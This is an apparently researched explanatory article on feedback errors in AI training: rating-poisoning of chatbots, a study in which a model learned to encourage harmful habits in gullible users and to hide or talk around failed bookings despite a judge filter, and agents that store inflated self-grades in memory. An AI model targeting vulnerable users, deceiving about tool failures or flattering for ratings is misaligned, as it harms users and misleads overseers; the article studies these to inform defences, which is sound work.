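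The developer must also guess *K*. If the guess is too low, more false labels get through than the guarantee allows. If there is no attack, the removal only loses data. The theory covers only reversed labels in a fixed collection, whereas a chatbot's users can add as many new conversations as the developer accepts.

### Reviewing new claims

All of these defences judge a vote by who cast it or how well it fits the other votes. A human reviewer can instead check whether the claim is true, which would settle both the pharmacists' case and the Wag's. The strong results from Meta's paid annotators suggest that careful reviewers are worth their cost, although the annotators judged whether messages were good replies and weren't specifically checking facts.

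No company could review every rating, but most ratings don't introduce a new fact. A developer could use a program to find upvoted replies that make factual claims the previous checkpoint wouldn't normally make, and have people check only those. If 1% of a million ratings were flagged and each took three minutes to check, the work would take 500 hours, or about 13 weeks for one full-time reviewer. If many of the ratings repeat the same claim, as they would in an attack that needs hundreds of votes, the reviewer can check them together.

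Before a release, the developer could also ask the old and new checkpoints about the subjects of recent upvotes and compare their answers. If a false claim got through anyway, the developer could restore the old checkpoint and remove the votes that supported the claim from the next round of training, provided it still had a log of which accounts cast them.

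## Ratings from users who can be misled

Even honest users can give false ratings if a chatbot has misled them. If a chatbot claims to have booked a table when it hasn't, the customer will probably give it a thumbs-up, and training on that rating rewards the false claim. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that learned to give harmful advice to the few users who would reward it, while behaving normally with everyone else.

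### The experiment with simulated users

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already undergone safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In every round, the researchers generated thousands of conversations, labelled the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the model on those labels with KTO. They used the retrained model in the next round.

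| Setting | The user's situation | What earned good ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Struggles with a habit such as gambling, drinking or violence | Encouraging the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or a table, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claiming that the booking succeeded, or avoiding the subject |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skipping medication | Leaving out the risks, so that the user did it and enjoyed it |
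| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agreeing strongly, however extreme the opinion |

When every simulated user rated this way, harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. It is reasonable to assume that all users would do so for bookings, because no customer can see the error message. The assumption is much less reasonable for therapy, where many people would prefer honest advice.

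The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful habit, and the others gave high ratings to replies that helped them change. The model also received notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

Even when only 2% of the users could be misled, the model learned to recognise them from the notes and encourage their habits. In one comparison, a restaurant owner asked for help after yelling at his staff. The model suggested exploring the causes of his anger when the notes described him as open to feedback, but told him to yell more often when they described him as someone who considered the chatbot infallible.

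### Why training singles them out

The ratings explain this result. The table shows the average rating each group gave to three versions of the therapy model. The last column combines the two groups' averages for a population in which 2% of users are gameable.

| Model | Gameable users | Other users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Trained only on gameable users | 8.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
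| Trained on 2% gameable users and 98% others | 6.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Most users (98%) would give terrible ratings to a model that encouraged their bad habits, but the other 2% would give poor ratings to a model that didn't. The model would therefore get the highest average rating by encouraging bad habits only in the 2%.

Training can produce this behaviour without any planning by the model. When a gameable user happens to get a slightly more encouraging reply, the rating is higher than usual, so training makes similar replies more likely after notes like that user's. Other users rate such replies lower than usual, so training makes them less likely after those users' notes. The two effects don't cancel out because the model's reply depends on its whole input, including the notes.

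This works only if the notes identify gameable users reliably enough. According to the table, encouraging a gameable user's habit gains about 4.3 points and encouraging anyone else's costs about 5.4. If *q* is the probability that a user is gameable, given what the model can read about them, encouragement pays when

*q* × 4.3 > (1 − *q*) × 5.4,

which means that *q* must be just over 55%. Suppose 200 of 10,000 users are gameable, and the notes describe 90% of them as dependent on the chatbot. If the notes also describe 1% of the other users that way, the description fits 180 gameable users and 98 others. About 65% of these people are gameable, so encouraging them pays. If the description fits 5% of the other users, only 27% are gameable and it doesn't pay.

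The researchers made the two groups easy to tell apart, but real profiles would probably be messier. They also tried other clues, in populations where half the users were gameable. In one test, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target gameable users even faster than it had from notes about gullibility. In another test, there were no notes and both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they continued the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. If only 2% of users were gameable, a model relying on such a weak clue would target about 13 other users for every gameable one, which would probably not improve its ratings.

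In a blog post about the study, the researchers report that when there was a clear clue to which users were gameable, the amount of harmful behaviour towards them was almost the same whatever their share of the population. The researchers suggest that the number of examples matters more than the share, as in the experiments on poisoned training data.

### What an average hides

Training on the mixed population raised the model's ratings by 2.2 points among gameable users and by less than half a point among everyone else. A developer who looked only at ratings would see an improvement, and separating the ratings by group would make the update look best for the gameable users, whom it harmed.

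An independent measure of quality could reveal the harm, but not if the developer looks only at the average. Suppose expert reviewers give the old model's replies 90 points out of 100 for both groups. They give the new model 92 for its replies to most users and 10 for its replies to gameable ones. Its average is

0.98 × 92 + 0.02 × 10 = 90.4,

which is slightly better than before. If the chatbot has a million users, 20,000 of them now get terrible advice.

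Standard benchmarks can miss the problem because their prompts don't contain the clue that triggers the behaviour. In a test of toxic language, the original model produced at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts on 12% of prompts. After training with users of whom 2% were gameable, it did so on 10%. Its scores on two sycophancy tests barely changed.

A better test is to send the same message with different notes about the user and compare the replies. When the researchers did this, even a short description of a gameable user changed the model's advice. But the tester has to include the right clue, and few testers would think to check whether the model gives worse advice to people who like red. Profiles from the training conversations would be more likely to contain the clue the model had learned.

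Testers can also measure a model's effect on people directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in the US, the UK and India that measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether participants change their beliefs or behaviour.

### Adding safety data

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. The examples came from two public collections of human preferences, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Adding them did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data.

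A therapy model trained with added HH-RLHF data produced toxic completions on 4% of benchmark prompts, compared with 12% for the original model, but it still encouraged harmful habits. The safety data had evidently taught it to behave well on ordinary prompts without changing its behavior in therapy conversations. A developer who relied on the benchmark would have considered the trained model safer than the original.

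### Filtering with a model judge

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour
- a more detailed set of principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with the filter removing anything above 2
- the general instruction again, but with harmful replies used as negative examples instead of being discarded

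Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the harm score and negative examples did not add up when the two were combined. The researchers found two different reasons for the failures.

In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce them, possibly by extrapolating from borderline cases. Suppose the filter discards replies with harm scores above 2, and a user prefers a reply that scores 1.8 to one that scores 1.2. Training then moves the model towards more harmful replies and may carry it past the limit. The filter does nothing to push the model back, because it only discards replies above the limit. The blog post concludes that removing every clearly harmful example may not be enough if users consistently prefer the slightly more harmful of two acceptable replies.

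In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed many harmful replies because they were subtle. Without a filter, the booking model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The filter stopped these lies, but the model then began to talk users out of booking. One user wanted a pass for a film festival and was worried about reading subtitles. The model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning that the ticket system had failed. The judge could see the error message and had been told that hiding errors from the user was deceptive, but it still let many such replies through.

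This change made the deception harder to detect. A customer with a false booking will find out on arrival, but one who has decided to stay at home may never suspect anything. In a talk called *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compared the problem to whack-a-mole. As long as users' ratings reward deception, blocking one form can lead the model to another.

A narrower check might work better for bookings. A program could find every failed tool call and test whether the next reply mentions the failure, which would catch both the lies and the changes of subject. The researchers didn't try this, and it wouldn't help with therapy, where no log records the right answer.

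Developers could also withhold information about users from the model. A model usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who rate its replies, so it can't adapt to their individual weaknesses. But withholding information protects users only partly, since their messages can also reveal their weaknesses, and it makes the chatbot less personal. Even *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which argues for adapting models to individuals, warns that this would give models powerful ways to manipulate people.

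Reading the model's reasoning may not expose the problem either. When the researchers asked a trained therapy model to write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain a user would die from taking methamphetamine, yet only one of 20 replies advised against it. The training had not involved written reasoning, so these justifications appeared without direct reward.

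### How realistic the simulation is

The experiment shows what training can do if gameable users exist, but it can't show how common they are, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to reward harmful encouragement. The researchers also acknowledge that some settings were unrealistic. For instance, the booking tool always failed, and users in the advice setting tended to enjoy their harmful choices. The model replied only once or twice in each conversation. The same problems appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are small by current standards.

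To support their simulation, the researchers cited a study with human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. They concluded that training on human feedback could make a model better at convincing people that wrong answers were correct.

That support is now much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs that made the original study's training setup unrealistic and prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. Carroll had also co-led the 2024 simulation, so is not someone inclined to dismiss the risk. The three say that their own evidence isn't comprehensive and that paid annotators' feedback differs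 in important ways from users' feedback. Their critique removes evidence that supported the simulation but doesn't refute the simulation itself.

### Evidence from real users

Meta's experiment with Love Reactions used real ratings and a much larger model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that the reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely like being refused. Removing unsafe examples from its training data helped only marginally, so the researchers kept them and relied on a separate safety reward. Safety scores still fell in both versions trained on Love Reactions. This confirms that real users' approval can conflict with safety and that filtering may not resolve the conflict. The researchers didn't test whether the model treated some users differently.

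*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that some users reward potentially harmful replies. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could give users false beliefs or lead them to judgments or actions that didn't reflect their values. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' elaborate theories that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote personal messages that users sent and later regretted.

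Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received thumbs-up ratings more often than average.

These users resemble the gameable ones in the simulation, at least in what they reward. A rate of one in 300 is well below 2%, but a million conversations would still include about 3,300 with severely vulnerable users. If the number of examples matters more than their share, that could be enough for a model to learn from. However, Sharma and colleagues only observed existing conversations. They didn't show that training on ratings had caused the harmful replies, or that Claude had learned to single out vulnerable people.

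They also used invented prompts to test a preference model, which scores replies as a reward model does. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes preferred the reply with more potential for harm. A developer who replaced users' ratings with such a model's scores could therefore still reward some of the same behaviour.

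## AI agents that store their own mistakes

An AI agent can learn from what it saves in its memory, without any change to its model. This is faster and cheaper than retraining, which a developer must do for a chatbot to learn from ratings. But the agent often has to judge its own work, so it may save a mistake as an example to follow.

### How the memory works

Suppose a company's agent answers questions about sales by writing database queries. When someone asks how many orders came from Ohio last year, the agent goes through four steps:

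1. It searches its memory for similar questions and reads the closest few, along with the query it wrote for each and a score.
2. It writes a new query, using the old ones as examples.
3. It grades the new query, or another model does.
4. It saves the question, the query and the score.

If an agent's query counts cancelled orders by mistake and the agent grades it as correct, it may repeat the mistake in its next answer about orders. A researcher running a benchmark could check the result against the known answer, but an agent at work usually has nothing to check it against.

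Agents also save facts and lessons. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, gives a user's home city and a project's software framework as examples of facts. A lesson is a rule that the agent infers from earlier tasks, such as "leave out cancelled orders".

### False statements by users

A user can accidentally put a false fact into an agent's memory. Suppose someone tells the agent that the shop accepts returns for 90 days, when the limit is 30. If the agent saves this as a fact, it may repeat the error in a letter to a customer weeks later.

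*DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for agents' long-term memory, counts a statement as a fact only if it is stable, a third party could verify it, and it comes from the user. The agent's own replies and tool results don't qualify. This stops the agent from saving its own guesses as facts, but the false return policy would pass, because the rule doesn't require anyone to have verified it.

Remembered user statements can change a model's answers to factual questions. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), adding one that pointed to a wrong answer raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of sycophantic answers from 24.3% to 52.3%, the largest increase among the models in that test.

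The way an agent saves conversations can make it more likely to agree with users' mistakes. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three memory systems with five families of models, using generated conversations in which users expressed plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and morals. Memory increased sycophancy in every condition, with rates up to 40% higher than when the model could read the conversation itself. This seemed to happen mainly because the memory systems saved short snippets of what users said and dropped the context that corrected them. For example, if a user said a limit was 90 days and the agent replied that it was 30, only the user's 90 would go into the memory. Three small changes to one memory system greatly reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts.

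The agent could instead save the statement as a claim, such as "the user said that returns are open for 90 days". *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) also stores each claim's origin, supporting evidence and a degree of belief. A label like this gives the agent a reason to check the claim, but it can also make the claim seem more authoritative. *PersistBench* (2026) describes models that deferred to a user's clearly wrong opinion because the models' memory recorded the user as an expert.

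### Inflated scores

Agents can also make mistakes when they grade their own work. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models grade their own answers to factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The method for establishing the correct answers wasn't quite the same for each model, so these figures don't show which one grades itself best.

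A wrong grade does more harm in a memory than elsewhere, because the agent may use the scores to decide which cases to reuse. Suppose every correct memory has a score of 1, and every wrong one should have 0 but gets an inflated score of *b*. The agent retrieves each memory with a probability proportional to e<sup>score/*T*</sup>, where *T* is the temperature. A lower temperature favours high scores more strongly. With *W* wrong and *R* right memories, inflation multiplies the wrong ones' share of retrievals by

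*A* = e<sup>*b*/*T*</sup> × (*W* + *R*e<sup>1/*T*</sup>) / (*W*e<sup>*b*/*T*</sup> + *R*e<sup>1/*T*</sup>).

For example, take 10 wrong and 90 right memories, an inflated score of 0.8 and a temperature of 0.5.

| Score of wrong memories | Weight of each wrong memory | Weight of each right memory | Wrong memories' share of retrievals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accurate) | 1 | 7.39 | 10 / 675 = 1.5% |
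| 0.8 (inflated) | 4.95 | 7.39 | 49.5 / 714.5 = 6.9% |

The agent now retrieves wrong memories about 4.7 times as often, at a rate of 6.9%. Picking memories at random would give a rate of 10%, so even these inflated scores are better than no scores, but they become useless when wrong memories also score 1.

At a temperature of 0.2, inflation makes wrong memories over 50 times as common, but their share only rises from 0.07% to 3.9%.

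### Retrieval by similarity

If an agent retrieves past tasks by similarity alone, inflated scores can still make wrong memories more influential, though they don't make those memories come up more often. Many agents see the score next to each case and treat a high score as a sign that the case is worth copying. If a case marked correct influences the next answer four times as much as the same case marked wrong, marking a wrong case correct quadruples its influence.

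Asadolahi and colleagues measured how wrong cases affected an agent that answered all 1,534 development questions in BIRD, a benchmark of questions about real databases. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar cases. It got 32% of questions wrong when none of the four was a wrong query marked correct, and 61% wrong when all four were.

Bad memories might turn up more often on hard questions, which might also cause errors by themselves. The researchers therefore looked separately at simple, moderate and challenging questions, and the relationship held in each group. But questions about the same confusing table could share a difficulty that these three broad groups don't capture, so some of the gap may not come from the memories.

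The agent's grades barely filtered out its mistakes. It approved 90% of its correct queries but also 76% of its wrong ones. As a result, 42% of the queries it approved were wrong, compared with about 46% of all its queries. If it had approved only 20% of its wrong queries, about 16% of the approved queries would have been wrong.

The researchers' simple mathematical model of the loop predicts that 28% of approved queries would be wrong if past mistakes had no influence on later ones, and 45% if they did. The actual figure was 42%, much closer to the second prediction. However, the 28% assumes that an agent with a clean memory would get 32% of all questions wrong. If the questions answered with a clean memory were easier than average, 28% is too low, and the loop did less damage than the comparison implies.

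### Grading by another model

A stronger model could regrade the memories, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent. Asadolahi and colleagues tested several checks on Claude Haiku 4.5's factual answers and used each one to lower scores that seemed too high. The table gives the results as correlations. The agent's uncorrected scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth.

| Check | Its errors and the agent's inflation | Its scores and the truth | Corrected scores and the truth |
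|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, answering repeatedly | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Same model, as a critical judge | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Outside evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

GPT-5.4 was the best model judge, but it improved the scores only slightly. Combining the three GPT models didn't help, because they tended to make the same errors. Even when all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time.

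To correct the agent's scores well, a check must have scores that track the true values and errors that are independent of the agent's. If the agent's score is *r*, the check's score is *V* and the true value is *U*, then the agent's inflation is *b* = *r* − *U* and the check's error is *V* − *U*. The error-independence condition requires the correlation between these two errors to be near zero.

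Suppose the agent overrates a wrong answer by 0.8 and a correction moves the score halfway towards the check's score. The check may repeat a share β of the agent's inflation. Leaving aside the check's other errors, the inflation that remains is

0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × (1 − β)).

This value is 0.4 if the check repeats none of the agent's inflation, 0.6 if it repeats half and 0.8 if it repeats all of it. The researchers call independence a necessary condition, but by their own formula a partly independent check still helps somewhat, while one that repeats all of the inflation can't help at all.

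The successful check had an unusual advantage because outside evidence on a factual question often contains the answer. For other tasks, independent information might come from running or testing a program, or from checking that a cited document supports the claim.

### Correcting a database agent

For the database agent, Asadolahi and colleagues looked for signs of failure that don't require the right answer:

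- The query crashed, took too long or gave different results when run twice.
- It returned nothing although the question called for an answer.
- It searched for a name or other text that wasn't in the question, which suggests that the agent had copied it from another case.

When the program found one of these signs, it changed the stored grade to "wrong". It left the query in the memory and didn't try to answer the question again. The table shows the percentage of questions each version of the agent answered correctly in two runs, with the questions in a different order in each.

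| Agent | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Corrected memory | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

Self-graded memory led to about 25 more correct answers than no memory, and correcting the grades added about 44 more. The gain from correcting the grades is unlikely to be due to chance in either run, but it was twice as large in the second run, so its true size is uncertain.

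The program missed many wrong queries, but about 90% of those it flagged really were wrong. This matters more than how many it caught, because it changes only the grades of flagged queries. If correcting a bad memory gains *g* on average and wrongly downgrading a good one loses *h*, the correction helps when the share of flags that are right is above

*h* / (*g* + *h*).

That is 50% if the gain and the loss are equal, and 75% if the loss is three times as large.

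Self-graded memory can be useful even without correction. Asadolahi and colleagues cite ReasoningBank, a 2025 system that improved by judging its own successes and failures and saving strategies from both. They conclude that self-grading helps when work that looks right usually is right. It should work best where mistakes are obvious, as when a program crashes, and worst where they are hard to see, as when a query runs normally but wrongly counts cancelled orders.

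### Wrong lessons

An agent can succeed at a task and still draw the wrong lesson from it, so accurate scores don't prevent every error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) argue in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that such a lesson can return even after someone deletes it.

Suppose a household robot is looking for a mug, finds it in a drawer and saves the rule "always search the drawers first". On later tasks it follows the rule and often succeeds eventually. When it reviews its records of these tasks for new lessons, it sees many successes that began with a search of the drawers, and may infer the same rule again. Deleting the original rule doesn't change those records or any other rules the robot has already inferred from them.

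Automatic forgetting may not help either. Lam and colleagues describe a formula that gives a memory less weight the longer the agent goes without retrieving it. This would clear out unneeded notes, but the robot would keep its rule about drawers because it uses the rule every day.

### Temporary guidance

Wang and colleagues propose keeping the records of past tasks and discarding the lessons. For each new task, their agent retrieves up to five similar records and uses them in one of four ways:

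- It reads the records directly.
- It extracts useful patterns of action from successes.
- It writes an overall plan based on successes.
- It writes warnings based on failures, with one success for comparison if available.

After the task, it deletes any guidance it wrote and saves only what it did and whether it succeeded.

To choose among the four, the agent looks at up to ten similar past tasks. It gives each method a score of

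average reward + 0.5 × √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of similar tasks and *n* is how many of them used that method. A success earns 1 and a failure 0, minus 0.05 if writing the guidance took an extra call to the model. Suppose that ten similar tasks all count equally, and that warnings succeeded in three out of four and plans in one out of two. Warnings score 0.70 + 0.38 = 1.08 and plans 0.45 + 0.54 = 0.99. The agent chooses warnings, although the second term gives plans a larger bonus because it has tried them less. In the actual system, closer and more recent tasks count for more.

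The tests used household tasks, online shopping and school science experiments, all in text-based simulations. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, then attempted new tasks with its memory frozen. It was always told whether it had really succeeded, so it never learned from inflated scores. The table gives the average success rate on the three kinds of task.

| What the agent keeps | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B | Average |
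|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% | 49.3% |
| Records | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 59.9% |

On average, every kind of memory was better than none. However, adding saved lessons to the records lowered Llama's success rate by about ten points and Qwen's by about five, but raised Gemma's by about two. Temporary guidance did best on average and needed about as many model calls as records alone.

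It didn't score highest on every test. With Gemma, it did slightly worse on household tasks (97.3% against 98.0%) than Reflexion, an older method in which the agent writes and keeps reflections on its failures. Keeping both records and lessons did better on science experiments (56.3% against 54.1%). Both gaps are small compared with the variation between runs.

A more direct comparison kept the method of writing guidance the same and varied only whether the agent saved the guidance afterwards. Agents did better in all four tests when they discarded it. The difference was largest for Llama on household tasks, where it succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it saved it. The difference was smallest for Qwen on the same tasks, at 3.3 percentage points.

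These results show that saving lessons can do harm, but they don't show that the harm came from deleted lessons returning. Old lessons might instead have misled the agent each time it read them. The researchers also traced which lessons came from work that used earlier lessons. They counted a lesson as suspect if the agent did worse on the tasks where it retrieved that lesson. Lessons with a suspect ancestor were up to 55 percentage points more likely to be suspect themselves. But the agent may have done worse on those tasks because they were harder.

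Reviewing lessons had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 screened new lessons for an agent that kept only lessons, the agent's success rate at shopping rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened lessons to the agent with temporary guidance lowered that agent's success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. In six tests against a method that kept all lessons, a method that regularly deleted the least successful ones did better only once, although the two methods also differed in other ways.

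Discarding lessons means losing good ones, which can help a lot. In a test of 30 tasks involving everyday apps, Qwen completed 23% without lessons, 40% with correct lessons and 20% with wrong ones, a gain of five tasks and a loss of about one. The method also doesn't fully break the feedback loop, since temporary guidance influences the actions that the agent records.

### Testing a lesson before saving it

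*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for a way to keep the good lessons. The agent must state when a lesson applies, what to do differently, what result to expect and how to check it. It then tries the lesson temporarily on three sets of tasks.

Suppose a travel agent program successfully changes a passenger's flight by cancelling the booking and making a new one. It would test this lesson on:

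- 8 cases where the lesson should help, such as other refundable tickets
- 16 cases meant to expose its limits, such as tickets that the airline won't refund
- 16 tasks that the agent can already do, to make sure it still can.

With the default settings, the agent saves the lesson only if it raises the average score in the first set by at least three points, fails in at most 5% of the cases in the second set, and lowers the score in the third by at most one point. The second set has 16 cases, so the lesson must pass all of them, because even one failure is 6.25%. If the lesson fails only in certain situations, the agent can narrow it once, for instance to refundable tickets, and test it again.

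In one run, the agent considered 380 lessons and saved 104. It rejected 101 others that had helped enough in the first set but did too much damage elsewhere. These failed in 22.8% of the cases meant to expose their limits, compared with 1.3% for the saved lessons. An agent that checked only whether a lesson helped on similar tasks would have kept many of the rejected ones.

Overall, 3.6% of the lessons that the agent saved were harmful. Without the cases meant to expose a lesson's limits, 10.6% were harmful, and the agent's success rate on web tasks fell from 39.8% to 37.4%. When Tang and colleagues had a language model judge the lessons instead of testing them, the success rate was even lower, at 36.7%. This fits the finding that a model's opinion doesn't adequately replace independent evidence.

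The tests are still too few to rule out an occasional problem. A lesson that fails in 10% of difficult cases has a 19% chance of passing all 16 tests. To be 95% confident that a lesson fails less than 5% of the time, the agent would need 59 cases without a failure. Testing also takes many attempts, since running 40 tasks with and without each lesson can require 80. The method also requires tasks with a checkable result. Harmful lessons were rarest in mathematics and coding, where checking is easiest, and most common in tests of memory for long conversations.

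### When the only evidence is the memory

Sometimes an agent cannot test what it has saved. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent repeatedly answers a question from its own records and saves each answer as another record.

The question concerned a made-up figure for an invented company, so no model could already know the answer. In the main experiment, the memory started with one correct record and nine with a wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, the agent read eight randomly chosen records, answered the question and added its answer to the memory, without ever deleting a record.

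Most runs ended with the memory either mostly right or mostly wrong. In 220 runs with five fairly small models, 173 ended with more than half the records false, and in many of those runs almost all the records were false. Only 3.6% of runs ended with between about 31% and 51% of the records false, compared with the 21% expected if the results had been spread evenly.

Small differences at the start could decide the outcome. In two runs with Gemma 3 27B, the agent first read seven false records and one true one. In one run it gave the true answer, and the memory ended up 7% false. In the other it gave the false answer, and the memory ended up 99% false.

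Following nine records out of ten was reasonable when the models had no other evidence. Larger models had the same problem in a further test, where 85% of their runs ended mostly false, including all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Prior knowledge helped. In a test with the names of real capital cities, models that read only false records repeated the error 71% of the time for the facts they had learned least well and 41% of the time for those they had learned best.

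### Early corrections, agreement and labels

Chen and colleagues also tested ways to keep the memory accurate. Adding a total of 15 correct records helped more if they came early.

| When the agent received 15 correct records | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|
| At the start | 20% |
| Evenly spread | 33% |
| At the end | 40% |
| Never | 47% |

Each row covers only 15 runs, but the order of the three schedules stayed the same when the researchers increased this to 220. Timing matters because adding the same number of true records changes a small memory more than a large one. If nine of ten records are false, adding 15 true ones reduces the false share from 90% to 36%. In a memory of 145 records with the same false share, adding 15 reduces it only to about 82%. A developer with a limited budget for human checking should therefore spend much of it when the agent is new.

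Another defence is to save only answers that agree with existing information. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) proposes using self-consistency to decide which memories to save. Chen and colleagues tested a simpler version that saved a new record only if it agreed with the majority already in memory. This did no harm when the memory started mostly true, but when it started mostly false, the rule rejected the corrections and the memory ended up about 99% false with every model. The researchers don't claim that more sophisticated filters would fail the same way.

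Labelling the source of each record helped only if the label indicated whether the record was likely to be true. Marking a record as the agent's own doesn't help much if the agent's records are right about as often as the others. Likewise, labelling the 90-day return policy as a user's claim would help most if the agent also knew how often that user was right about such things.

These results depend on how the agent searches its memory. When a search for the most similar text replaced random selection, the agent kept reading nearly the same records at every step. With one false record out of ten at the start, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53% to 3%. With nine false records, it rose from about 90% to 100%. Similarity search therefore tended to preserve whatever was in the memory at the start. It couldn't pick out the true records because the question gave no clue to the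 right figure.

The results also depend on the agent never deleting anything, so the original correct record always survived. In a separate test with memories that were 90% false, four models answered correctly 12% to 23% of the time on a single attempt. When they tried eight times with different random records, at least one answer was right for 63% to 75% of the questions. Correct records were still in memory, but the agent had no reliable way to recognise them. An agent that can overwrite its records could remove the false ones, but it could also delete the last correct one.

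## What the cases share, and which guard-rails work

In all eight cases, collecting more of the same feedback would not alone have fixed the error. The table shows why, and also how people noticed each error and what they did about it.

| Case | Signal | How the error entered | Why more data didn't cure it | How people noticed it | What repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search clicks | Clicks | People favoured results near the top | Top results kept getting the extra clicks | Eye tracking and reordered results | Weighted clicks and random swaps, with mixed results |
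| Agents choosing from lists | Agents' choices | Agents took the first offer or followed popularity counts | Copies of a model repeat the same judgment | Shuffled lists and markets without counts | Shuffling and hiding counts, in part |
| Chat logs | Users' next messages | Systems took personal requests for corrections | They misread similar messages the same way | Hand-labelled chats and uneven test scores | Filters and sorting of requests, in part |
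| ChatGPT's flattery | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Users often liked agreeable replies | More votes measured the same liking | Behaviour after release, which some testers had sensed earlier | A rollback, then training against flattery |
| Coding assistant | Edits and users' reactions | Avoiding a task could score better than trying it | The model got better at using the loophole | Monitoring, at least for the lost edits | Changes to the reward |
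| False ratings | Votes | Attackers upvoted false claims | Honest users rarely rated the same claims | Tests for claims the researchers had planted | No full repair; vote caps and reviewers could help |
| Misled users | Ratings from simulated users | Some users rewarded harmful replies | The model treated those users differently | The same message with different notes about the user | No reliable repair |
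| Agents' memories | Agents' own grades | Agents approved wrong answers | New answers copied old mistakes | Comparison with known answers | Evidence from running the queries, and tests of new lessons |

Researchers found six of these errors through experiments or hand-labelled data. Only OpenAI and Cursor found theirs in products that people were already using. Other products may well have similar errors that nobody has looked for.

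### Similarities and differences

In every case, the system helped produce the feedback it learned from. Searchers clicked on results the engine had placed near the top, attackers could vote only on what the chatbot had written, and agents graded answers they had partly copied from earlier ones. The feedback therefore couldn't show how people would have reacted to different output.

The first check also tended to have the same flaw as the signal. OpenAI tested a model trained on thumbs-up ratings by counting thumbs-up ratings. A marketplace that checks its ranking against agents' bookings will find that the two agree, because the ranking influenced the bookings. Such a check does harm if it makes the developer more confident in a bad change.

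The cases differ in who causes the error. An attacker looks for ways around a defence, whereas a searcher who clicks the first result does not. A cap on each user's votes limits the influence of a hostile minority, but it can't correct position bias, the tendency of most users to favour results that are ranked higher.

The cases also differ in how many people the error affects. A bad search ranking affects everyone who runs that search, whereas the chatbot that learned to exploit a few users harmed only those users.

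Some errors are also much easier to undo than others. A search engine can recalculate a ranking from its logs, and a chatbot company can restore an old model, but neither can undo what someone has already done because of bad advice.

### Evidence from outside the loop

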